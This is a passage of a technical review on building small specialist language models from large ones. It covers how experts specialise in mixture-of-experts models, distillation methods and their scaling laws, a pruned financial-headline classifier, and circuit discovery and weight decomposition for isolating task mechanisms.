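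Experts in other models show less sign of specialising by topic. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters and grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. The groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A coding model and a legal model both need prepositions, so experts of this kind are hard to remove whatever the subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) takes an intermediate view, that experts specialise in very small tasks. In its examples, early layers handle word forms, deeper ones retrieve knowledge of a subject, and late ones enforce formatting.

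*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) suggests that a typical expert has several unrelated specialities, much as a neuron does under superposition. The study examined GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the translation study, with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features. For each expert in one layer, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. An expert devoted to one topic would have all its features in one group. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups, compared with 16.6 for features assigned at random, so the experts had some thematic unity but not much.

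Ordinary training may discourage specialisation by topic. Developers usually penalise a router that uses some experts much more than others, because rarely used experts learn little. They often apply the penalty to a small batch of documents at a time. If a batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject across the experts to use them all equally.

Wang and colleagues trained a second model, EMO, in which the router first selects a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. The penalty for uneven use of experts applies across many documents, so different documents can have different pools. Tokens now group by topics such as health or US politics, without anyone having to label the subjects. When the researchers kept only the best quarter of the experts for each academic subject, the ordinary model lost about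 10 points of accuracy and EMO lost about 1. With an eighth of the experts, the ordinary model lost 15 points and EMO lost 3.

The full EMO was roughly as good as the ordinary model, though both were weak by current standards, solving only 12% and 14% of GSM8K problems. It is still unknown whether the method would keep skills separate in a model that can write long programs. The method also has to be used for most of the model's training to work well. When Wang and colleagues applied it to an ordinary model only in a final phase of training, the experts became somewhat more separable, but less so than in EMO.

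## Distilling a large model into a small specialist

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy a large one, the teacher. The student can arrange the task in its weights quite differently from the teacher, so there is no need to decide which neurons or experts to keep. Building on earlier work by Rich Caruana's group, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They suspected that researchers had been slow to try it because people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its parameter values. If knowledge is instead a mapping from inputs to outputs, it can be transferred to a network of a different shape.

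### Soft targets

Ordinary training labels identify only the right answer. The teacher's probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues call soft targets, also show how the wrong answers compare. In their example, a network shown a photograph of a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck", but a far smaller one to "carrot". A student that learns these ratios learns something about how the teacher generalises, and can often be trained on fewer examples.

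Some of these probabilities are so small that they hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the *temperature*. The last layer of a network gives each possible answer *i* a score *z*ᵢ, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The temperature *T* is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more equal. During distillation both networks use the same *T*, and training minimises

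*T*² · KL(*P*‖*Q*),

where *P* and *Q* are the teacher's and student's probabilities at that temperature. The gradients shrink roughly as 1/*T*², so the factor *T*² keeps them at a similar size when an engineer changes the temperature. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

Suppose that at some point in a program the teacher's logits are 10 for a closing bracket, 4 for a comma and 0 for a colon, while the student's are 10 for the bracket, 0 for the comma and 4 for the colon.

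| | Bracket | Comma | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, *T* = 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Student, *T* = 1 | 99.75% | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| Teacher, *T* = 5 | 69.6% | 21.0% | 9.4% |
| Student, *T* = 5 | 69.6% | 9.4% | 21.0% |

At a temperature of 1, the KL divergence is about 0.01 nats, so the mistake would have almost no effect on training. At a temperature of 5, the divergence is 0.092 nats, and multiplying it by 25, the square of the temperature, gives a loss of 2.3.

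Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. Their teacher, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, with two hidden layers of 800, made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with ordinary training had none of the teacher's safeguards against overfitting. But the teacher had also trained on slightly shifted images, and the distilled network gained some of the benefit without training on any.

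The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. At first the student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mainly because it had learned that the answer "3" never occurs. After they raised a single number, the bias for that answer, it misread only 14. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had evidently conveyed what a 3 looks like. But when the training images contained only 7s and 8s, the student still got 13.2% of the test images wrong after a similar correction. A specialist might likewise learn from its teacher to handle inputs missing from its narrow training data, though it might also inherit unwanted traits.

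High temperatures don't seem to help when distilling language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students at a temperature of 1, and suspect that earlier results differed because those studies trained on the same examples repeatedly. It may also matter that text often has several plausible next tokens, so the teacher's probabilities are already fairly spread out.

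### Learning from the teacher's answers

An engineer can also train the student on the teacher's written answers as ordinary text. This works even if the teacher's owner sells access to its answers but keeps its probabilities private. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that training on sampled text has the same objective, on average, as training on the full probabilities. Each sampled token carries less information, though, so the student needs more of them.

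In 2023 researchers disagreed about how much a student could learn this way. Developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse.

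The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and the models used lists where ChatGPT did. One answer about a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

Imitating a large model on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge. Training on these examples raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on the test from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Training on broad conversations instead lowered the score to 15%. Part of the difference may come from the format of the answers, since the test accepts only exact matches and the narrow examples taught the model to answer in a few words.

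Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that developers of open models should work on better base models. Base models have improved greatly since then, and student models now also learn from long written reasoning, which shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

Recent results are far better than those of 2023. Thinking Machines Lab lists several small models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, the 671-billion-parameter model that Dong and colleagues pruned. After training on R1's answers to 800,000 prompts, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 69.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, and a 7-billion-parameter one scored 55.5%. The full R1 scored 77.1% in Dong and colleagues' tests. A later 8-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3 and trained on answers from an updated R1, scored 86%.

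A network of 8 billion parameters can do contest mathematics better than the original R1. This counts against the strongest version of the one-algorithm picture, in which serious reasoning needs most of a very large network. It doesn't show that reasoning is a separate part of R1, because the students all started as capable general models and may have used skills they already had. AIME problems are also short and have a single number as the answer, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the students handle long programs.

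### Correcting the student's own mistakes

A student trained only on the teacher's text gets no training in how to continue after its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of tokens, 63% of its answers contain one within the first 100 tokens. It then has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, and may make more mistakes.

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) trained the student on answers it generated itself, so the training text improved as the student did. For each position in an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities, averaged over the whole answer.

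Thinking Machines Lab compares ways of training a small model to ways of learning chess. Training on the teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning, which rewards only a correct final answer, is like playing without a coach and finding out only at the end whether you won. On-policy distillation is like having a strong player grade each of your moves.

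Many versions of distillation use the reverse KL divergence, KL(*Q*‖*P*), instead of the ordinary KL(*P*‖*Q*). The choice matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 49.5% to each of two good ways to continue a program and 1% to a bad one. Student A gives a third to each of the three, while student B gives 98% to one of the good continuations and 1% to each of the others. The ordinary divergence is lower for A (0.36, against 1.59 for B), because B gives only 1% to a continuation to which the teacher gives 49.5%. The reverse divergence is lower for B (0.63, against 0.91 for A), because A gives a third of its probability to the bad continuation.

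Reverse KL therefore favours a student that does one good thing reliably. Agarwal and colleagues found that it often produced better but less varied text, and that the best divergence depended on the task. Less variety may be acceptable for a coding specialist that only has to write one working program. But student B is much more confident than the teacher, which would cause trouble for software that relies on its probabilities.

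Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on students of 77 to 800 million parameters with a teacher of about 3 billion. The students' average improvement over their starting points was 2.1 times as large as with earlier distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school arithmetic. All the students had already had ordinary fine-tuning on the task, which the method needs because a teacher's feedback is of little use when the student's output is incoherent.

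The developers of Qwen3 compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's answers. Thinking Machines Lab gives their results:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

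Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result. Training on 400,000 written answers brought an 8-billion-parameter base model to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend, the company estimates that reaching 70% with more written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. The experiment is good evidence that on-policy distillation trains models with little computation, but the teacher in that stage also had 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't test whether a much smaller student can match its teacher.

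The grading is less reliable than the chess comparison suggests. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model had to work out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, and it did the arithmetic without considering that they would melt. Grading by the teacher's probabilities heavily penalised the words where the reasoning went wrong, but it barely penalised the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from what came before. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about later research, reports that grading one token at a time is surprisingly brittle on long tasks, where a student most needs to recover from its own mistakes.

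### When distillation beats ordinary training

If a developer has plenty of text, it isn't obvious that the student needs a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues studied this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They found that the student's final loss *L*ₛ follows the formula

*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *L*ₜ^(−*c*₀) · [1 + (*L*ₜ / (*d*₁*L*₀))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁) · (*A*/*N*ₛ^α + *B*/*D*ₛ^β)^γ.

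Here *L*ₜ is the teacher's loss, *N*ₛ is the number of parameters in the student, and *D*ₛ is the number of tokens used for distillation. *L*₀ is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The formula predicted students' losses to within about 1%.

The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, much as in the ordinary scaling law. The factors before it depend on how good the teacher is, as measured by its loss *L*ₜ. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through this loss, so they don't appear in the formula. Two teachers with the same loss should produce equally good students even if one is ten times larger.

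Distillation produced a better student model than ordinary training when the number of training tokens was modest. With enough tokens, ordinary training always caught up, and it overtook distillation unless the teacher suited the student very well. Larger students needed more tokens before ordinary training caught up.

The teacher also has to process every token. A forward pass takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes roughly 6. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and getting the probabilities from a teacher with 10 billion parameters takes another 2 × 10²¹. Without a teacher, the same total computation could train the student on more than four times as many tokens. Busbridge and colleagues found that training without a teacher always gives a better result if the developer must also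 train the teacher and will use it for only one student.

Distillation usually suits a developer who wants a Python specialist, because good teachers are free to download and text for a narrow task is limited. But the formula describes students trained from random weights on general English text, so its exact crossover points may not apply to a narrow task.

Distillation has also had mixed results outside this study. Busbridge and colleagues cite several families of language models, including Google's Gemma, in which distillation produced better models than ordinary training did. They also cite one report in which it produced worse ones.

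### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

In the formula, a better teacher lowers the first term but widens the gap between teacher and student. At some point the gap grows faster than the teacher improves, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues saw it in their language models: as they used better teachers, a student's loss fell and then rose.

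The explanation uses a simple model in which learning means adding up basic patterns. Suppose the correct answer is the sum of 16 patterns, each with weight 1, and the student can represent only the first four. For the teacher and the student each, the squares of the weights can add up to no more than 4.

Suppose there are 16 patterns, each with a correct weight of 1, and the student can copy only the first four. A weak teacher that has learned only those four can give each its full weight. The student copies them perfectly, so both models miss the other 12 patterns and have a squared error of 12. A stronger teacher that has learned all 16 has to spread its budget across them and gives each a weight of ½, which lowers its squared error to 16 × ¼ = 4. But the student now copies the first four at half their correct weight and still misses the other 12, so its error rises to 4 × ¼ + 12 = 13.

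Real networks don't have quite this kind of budget, but Busbridge and colleagues found a similar effect in small trained networks. Their task mixed easy cases, where the answer was the position of a marker, with harder ones that required looking something up. Widening the teacher helped a medium-sized student up to a point, then harmed it. Training a large teacher on more data could also harm the student, so the difference in size isn't the only cause.

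The capacity gap means the strongest available model may be a poor teacher. Busbridge and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier work, which are to stop the teacher's training early or to distil through models of intermediate size. A narrower task might also help, because the student would have to copy fewer patterns that are beyond it. Their experiments don't test this, since every student had to learn the whole range of web text.

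### A specialist for financial news

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), researchers at the chip company Nvidia, tested distillation on a very narrow task. They wanted a model that assigns a financial headline to one of 34 types of event, such as a product recall or a change of chief executive, or to "other". They used one language model to write 500,000 headlines and another, Qwen3-32B (32.8 billion parameters), to label them. Qwen3-32B was also the teacher.

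They made the student by pruning the teacher. In the main experiment they cut it in four equal steps to 16% of its original size, or 5.2 billion parameters, by removing whole layers and narrowing the rest. After each cut they distilled the original teacher into the pruned model. Each round used twice as many headlines as the one before, reaching 200,000 in the last.

Their main measure was macro F1. The F1 score for an event type is high only if the model finds most headlines of that type and rarely applies the label to others. Macro F1 averages these scores over all 35 classes, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. They also tracked MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%.

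| Model | Macro F1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 1, by definition | 83.6% |
| Unpruned, after the same kind of training | 0.847 | about 82% |
| Cut to 79% | 0.772 | 76.5% |
| Cut to 58% | 0.753 | 62.1% |
| Cut to 37% | 0.623 | 40.9% |
| Cut to 16% | 0.776 | 26.9% |
| Cut to 16% in one step | 0.713 | near chance |

A small specialist can keep a narrow skill while losing its general knowledge. The smallest model was as good at the task as one nearly five times its size, although it had lost almost everything that MMLU measures. The narrow training did not cause that loss, since the unpruned model had the same training and still scored about 82% on MMLU.

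Gradual pruning seems to help. Pruning in two steps gave a macro F1 of 0.739, and pruning in three gave 0.758. But the four-step model trained on 375,000 examples in total and the one-step model on 200,000, so some of the gain may come from extra training. The extra data in later rounds also helps explain why the 16% model did as well as the 79% one.

Lost knowledge probably did not cause the dip at 37%. Results at that size varied a lot between runs, and the model's probabilities for the correct classes barely changed. Under another pruning schedule, macro F1 fell to 0.10 at one step and recovered to 0.73 at the next. Ghita and colleagues think that pruning sometimes damages the model's ability to write a label in the right format, and that distillation can repair this damage.

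All these scores measure agreement with the teacher, because the "correct" labels are Qwen3-32B's own. If the teacher mislabels a headline and the student labels it correctly, the student's answer is marked wrong. The researchers suggest that experts check the teacher's labels on a few hundred headlines before anyone relies on them.

The teacher's labels are not fully consistent. The training labels came from Qwen's thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering, while the test labels came from its quick mode. Labels from thinking mode matched those from a different session only about 88% of the time. Ghita and colleagues attribute the unpruned model's shortfall of 0.15, about twice the further loss from compression, to changes caused by training. But some of the shortfall may come from disagreement between the two sets of labels. The 16% model's plain accuracy was 87.9%, so it may be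 closer to the best possible score than its macro F1 suggests.

### Training on reasoning traces

For most of their students, Ghita and colleagues used the teacher's reasoning as well as its labels. A reasoning trace can be hundreds of tokens long, and the label only a few, so in an ordinary average the label would hardly count. Training was unstable until they gave each part a fixed share of the loss:

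*L* = λ · (average loss on the label) + (1 − λ) · (average loss on the trace),

with λ = 0.5 working best. This gave the highest macro F1, and it also restored some general knowledge. After a single cut to 50% and no distillation, the pruned teacher scored 40.3% on MMLU. Another student, cut to 48% in one step, scored 46.9% after distillation on traces, and one that reached 50% in two steps scored 51.4%. These weren't the same pruned model, so the size of the recovery is approximate.

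Distilling only the teacher's probabilities for the label lowered MMLU scores instead, and they fell further as the amount of training data grew. Ghita and colleagues suggest that the traces keep the student closer to the teacher's general behaviour. A trace is a passage of ordinary English about companies and markets, and predicting it uses far more of the network than producing a two-word label. Some of the gain from training on traces may come from the student relearning how to answer exam questions in the right form, as the earlier pruning experiments also suggest.

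No method was best on every measure. Students trained on labels alone with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, had a lower macro F1 but gave better probabilities. A trading firm that acts only when the model is confident might prefer these students.

The task is also easy for a language model. Ghita and colleagues cite research in which BERT, an older and much smaller type of model, outperformed GPT models on financial sentiment after fine-tuning. A student of 5 billion parameters may therefore be much larger than this task requires. With different pruning schedules, the researchers got a macro F1 of 0.745 at 10% of the teacher's size and 0.643 at 5%. They tested only one teacher on one task with very short answers, and warn that results may differ on tasks involving longer text.

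### Pruning first, then distilling

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Michaud and colleagues, whose pruned Llama models did much better on Python than distilled ones. Their distilled models started from random weights and had to learn everything, including how to read English comments, from a limited amount of Python text.

A teacher's probabilities make each token more informative, but a new network still needs billions of tokens. A common rule of thumb, which Busbridge and colleagues used for many of their models, is to train a network with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens. Distillation can reduce that number, but a student trained on far less text will still perform poorly, however good its teacher is.

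Engineers now commonly prune the large model before distilling it, as Ghita and colleagues did, so that the student starts with trained weights and distillation only has to repair the damage from pruning. Hinton and colleagues had a similar idea in 2015, when they trained image classifiers to distinguish easily confused classes, such as types of mushroom. Each classifier started with the weights of a general one, and half of its training images came from outside its speciality to keep it from overfitting.

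A developer can also avoid pruning by starting with an existing small general model, as the makers of the R1 students did. TranslateGemma has shown how well such a model can do against a pruned one of the same size. Ghita and colleagues didn't include an unpruned small model in their comparison. Training a general model of about 5 billion parameters on the same headlines and traces would show whether anything in the pruned Qwen gave it an advantage, or whether any competent small model would have learned the task as well.

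## Isolating the mechanism a large model uses for a task

Distillation and pruning are meant to produce a small network that gives the right outputs, however it computes them. Isolating a mechanism instead means trying to extract, intact, the computation that the general model already performs. This is the most direct test of local simplicity.

### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit discovery usually starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, give the example of "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". The researcher runs the model on both, then repeats the first run, replacing one component's activity with its activity from the second. If the preference for "are" shrinks, the component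 helps carry the information that the subject is plural. The researcher scores every component this way, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and tests whether they are enough to perform the task.

Replacing components one at a time takes a separate run for each, so most studies estimate the effects from gradients, much as Michaud and colleagues did when they pruned Llama. The usual test of the finished circuit is its faithfulness. Let *m* be the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, measured as the difference between their logits. Then

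faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(corrupted)] / [*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted)].

Suppose the full model favours "are" by 4 on the clean prompt and "is" by 4 on the corrupted one, so *m* is 4 and −4 respectively. If the circuit favours "are" by 2, its faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the rest of the network keeps running, with its activity taken from the corrupted prompt. That activity still carries whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next. A circuit with 2.5% of a model's connections and a faithfulness of 0.9 is therefore far from being a working model 2.5% of the size. It accounts for the choice between "are" and "is", but producing English may still depend mostly on the other 97.5%.

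In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) used a similar replacement to study what fine-tuning adds to a model. Copying the activity of five components from a fine-tuned model into the original recovered more than 90% of the gain in the likelihood of correct answers, both on a general knowledge test and on biomedical questions. The original model still did everything else, so these components carried the improvement rather than the whole skill. Asiaee also trained small adapters in chosen parts of the network and found that their success depended on more than their location, so knowing where a skill acts doesn't guarantee that an engineer can rebuild it there.

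### Does each task have its own circuit?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* tested two properties a circuit needs to become a specialist. The first is consistency, which means that different inputs for the same task use the same components. The second is specificity, which means that removing the circuit harms that task more than others. The study covered five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and the ARC science questions.

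For each of 1,000 inputs per task, the researchers took the top-scoring 10% of components as that input's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these input circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and once with individual neurons.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical input's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
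| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and layers were consistent but hardly specific, probably because they contain entire MLP layers, each with thousands of neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. Almost any task would suffer from losing a whole layer, so the test could hardly have found specific circuits with components this large, even if each layer held many separate skills.

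The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but not consistent across inputs. The recurring neurons mattered far more to their own task than to others, but they made up only about 4% of what the method selected for a typical input. A specialist built from these neurons alone would lack nearly all the others that each input seems to use. Keeping every neuron selected for any input would avoid this, but the specialist would grow until new examples stopped adding neurons. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, gave much the same result.

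The answer also depends on how researchers score the components. Two scoring methods applied to the same task produced circuits of heads and layers with an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components as a fraction of all components in either circuit). With one of these methods, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The overlap between tasks may therefore partly reflect the kind of component that a method favours.

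Even one task may need several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four simple tasks and found a circuit for each variant. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each circuit also work on the other variant. In 86 pairs just one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B read a list of objects in boxes and had to say what a certain box contained. The circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

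A circuit found on mixed data can cover several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues combined the box task with addition, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for addition alone failed completely on boxes. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism, which is a problem for researchers who want to explain a single one. Engineers can benefit by including in the data every variant that the specialist should handle, but they have to think of the variants in advance and are most likely to miss unusual inputs.

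### Arithmetic and language

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, researchers removed only the components that a task didn't share with the task they compared it with. For every task except addition, this did about as much damage to other tasks as to the task itself, or more. Removing addition's unshared components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

Kisako and colleagues found a broader separation between arithmetic and language in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They defined each circuit as the top-scoring 2.5% of connections between the model's components. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" was similar to the one for "two times one plus three", so it didn't depend much on how the expression was written. When the models only had to spell out the same expression in words, they used a different circuit. Circuits for arithmetic generally failed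 on tests of grammar and word meaning, and vice versa. The circuits for choosing which part of an expression to calculate first and for finding the main word of a phrase couldn't replace each other, even though both tasks are about structure.

This result and the finding that removing one task's components harms every task can both be true. Removing a component that all tasks need will damage all of them, but keeping only the connections for grammar won't make a model add, even if addition uses many of the same components. A general model could therefore have a core that every task needs and connections specific to each task. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in two small models, where many tasks shared the early attention layers and narrower groups of tasks used the late ones.

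Arithmetic may also need a smaller circuit. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) searched Llama-7B for circuits made of features. The circuit for adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113 needed 198 features, compared with 487 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and 734 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The larger circuits also preserved less of the model's accuracy, 74% for HellaSwag against 87% for arithmetic.

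These counts are rough because the method leaves out attention heads, which are probably important for matching pronouns to names, and its features miss 15–20% of the variation in the network's activity. Modular addition also repeats one operation, while HellaSwag covers many everyday situations, so HellaSwag would probably need a larger circuit even if language were no more diffuse than arithmetic. A coding specialist needs both precise rules and ordinary English, so the results suggest that some of its skills will be much easier to isolate than others.

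### Facts, sums and reasoning

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated kinds of ability without first choosing a task. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage depends on a few precise directions, so its own loss is sharply curved along them. Other passages depend on different directions, so each of these directions is nearly flat when the loss is averaged over a large body of text. Directions that many inputs depend on stay curved in the average.

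For each weight matrix *W*, the researchers recorded the inputs *x* and the gradients *g* of the loss at the outputs, over about 20 million tokens. They calculated the average of *xx*ᵀ, whose eigenvectors *v*ⱼ are the main directions of the inputs, and the average of *gg*ᵀ, whose eigenvectors *u*ᵢ are the main directions of the gradients. The matrix is then exactly

*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, with *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ.

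Each piece *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ is a *rank-1* matrix: it reads the input along one direction and writes along another. The curvature of the loss along a piece is roughly λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is along *u*ᵢ and μⱼ measures how strongly the inputs point along *v*ⱼ. The researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

They did this to MLP matrices in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The edited model kept very different shares of its original scores:

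| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

One problem was to find the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model still reasoned correctly that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it added these up to 220 instead of 260. The edit also harmed the model's knowledge of rare facts more than its knowledge of common ones. The model still knew the largest cities of countries about as well as before, but its score on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%.

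These results are consistent with a shared core surrounded by narrower mechanisms, including one for arithmetic. They are weaker evidence that all reasoning happens in the core, because the edit changed only three layers and logical reasoning may rely mainly on other layers.

The method also can't be used as it stands to make a specialist model. It separates directions by how widely the model uses them, not by subject, so an edit that removed Roman dates would probably also remove the function names of an obscure Python library. The edited matrices are as large as before, so the model takes as much compute to run.

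### Splitting the weights into parts

The curvature method computes its pieces from a fixed formula, so nothing guarantees that each piece does one job. Parameter decomposition instead trains the pieces so that the model needs as few of them as possible for each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) first applied it to a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

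They start by writing every weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts and a remainder:

*W* = Σ *u*꜀*v*꜀ᵀ + Δ.

Part *c* measures how far the input extends along *v*꜀ and writes that amount along *u*꜀. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate features in superposition. A part can also span several attention heads, so a mechanism can cross the boundaries between the components that engineers usually prune.

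A second network then estimates how important each part is for each token. An importance *g*꜀ of 0 means that the part can go without changing the output, and 1 means that it must stay at full strength. The method tests these estimates by running the model with altered weights,

*W*′ = Σ *m*꜀*u*꜀*v*꜀ᵀ + *m*_ΔΔ,

where each *m*꜀ can take any value from *g*꜀ to 1, and *m*_Δ any value from 0 to 1. An adversary, which is another optimisation process, searches for the values that change the model's output most. Training adjusts the parts and the importance estimates to keep even this worst case close to the original output.

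The adversary prevents parts from being classified as unimportant just because their effects cancel. Suppose that on some input one part adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that always removed them together would classify both as unimportant, even though both are active. The adversary can remove just one, which changes the output by 5. Training must then either count the parts as important or find a decomposition without the cancelling pair.

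Training also includes a penalty, the sum of |*g*꜀|^*p* over all parts, averaged over tokens, where *p* is a positive number. Without it, counting every part as important would pass the adversarial test but explain nothing. With it, a part is counted as important on a token only if leaving it out would increase the error by more than the penalty for including it.

### A submodel for CSS

Decomposing a whole network takes a lot of computation, most of which is wasted if an engineer needs only the mechanism for one task. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) adapted decomposition to find only the parts of a network that process chosen inputs.

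Running the ordinary method on inputs from the target task alone doesn't work well, because they cover only some of the directions that the network can represent, and the parts can take arbitrary values along the others. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on two streams of text, one from the target task and one from the model's general training data. The remainder Δ always stays at full strength on general text, but the adversary can remove some or all of it on target text, so the rank-1 parts must work without it there. The penalty on active parts applies to both streams, which pushes any mechanism that the target task doesn't use into Δ.

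They applied this to the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, targeting CSS, the language that sets the layout and colours of web pages. The targeted method found 1,638 parts, compared with 9,972 in the decomposition of the whole model, and used about 7% as much computation. On average, about 90 parts were active at once on CSS.

The researchers then ran a model made only of the 1,638 parts. Its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 nats on CSS and at least 2 nats on every other language they tried. It tended to predict "the" on English and "count" on Python, whatever came before.

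A divergence of 0.6 nats is a substantial error. If the original model were certain of the next token, a submodel with this divergence would give that token a probability of 55%. At 2 nats, it would give 14%. If CSS files followed the original model's probabilities exactly, the submodel's loss on them would be 0.6 nats higher than the original's, and its perplexity 1.8 times as high. The edit that Merullo and colleagues made to OLMo raised its perplexity on general text from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of just 0.18 nats, yet its mathematics score fell by about a third. The submodel's errors on some tokens may also be much larger than the average.

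The submodel has captured much of what the model does with CSS, but not enough to replace it. It might become a replacement with some recovery training, which Llama needed to return to its original loss, but the retrained model would no longer consist purely of the original mechanism. The shortfall doesn't seem to come from targeting, since the targeted method reproduced the model's behaviour on CSS at least as accurately as the full decomposition did.

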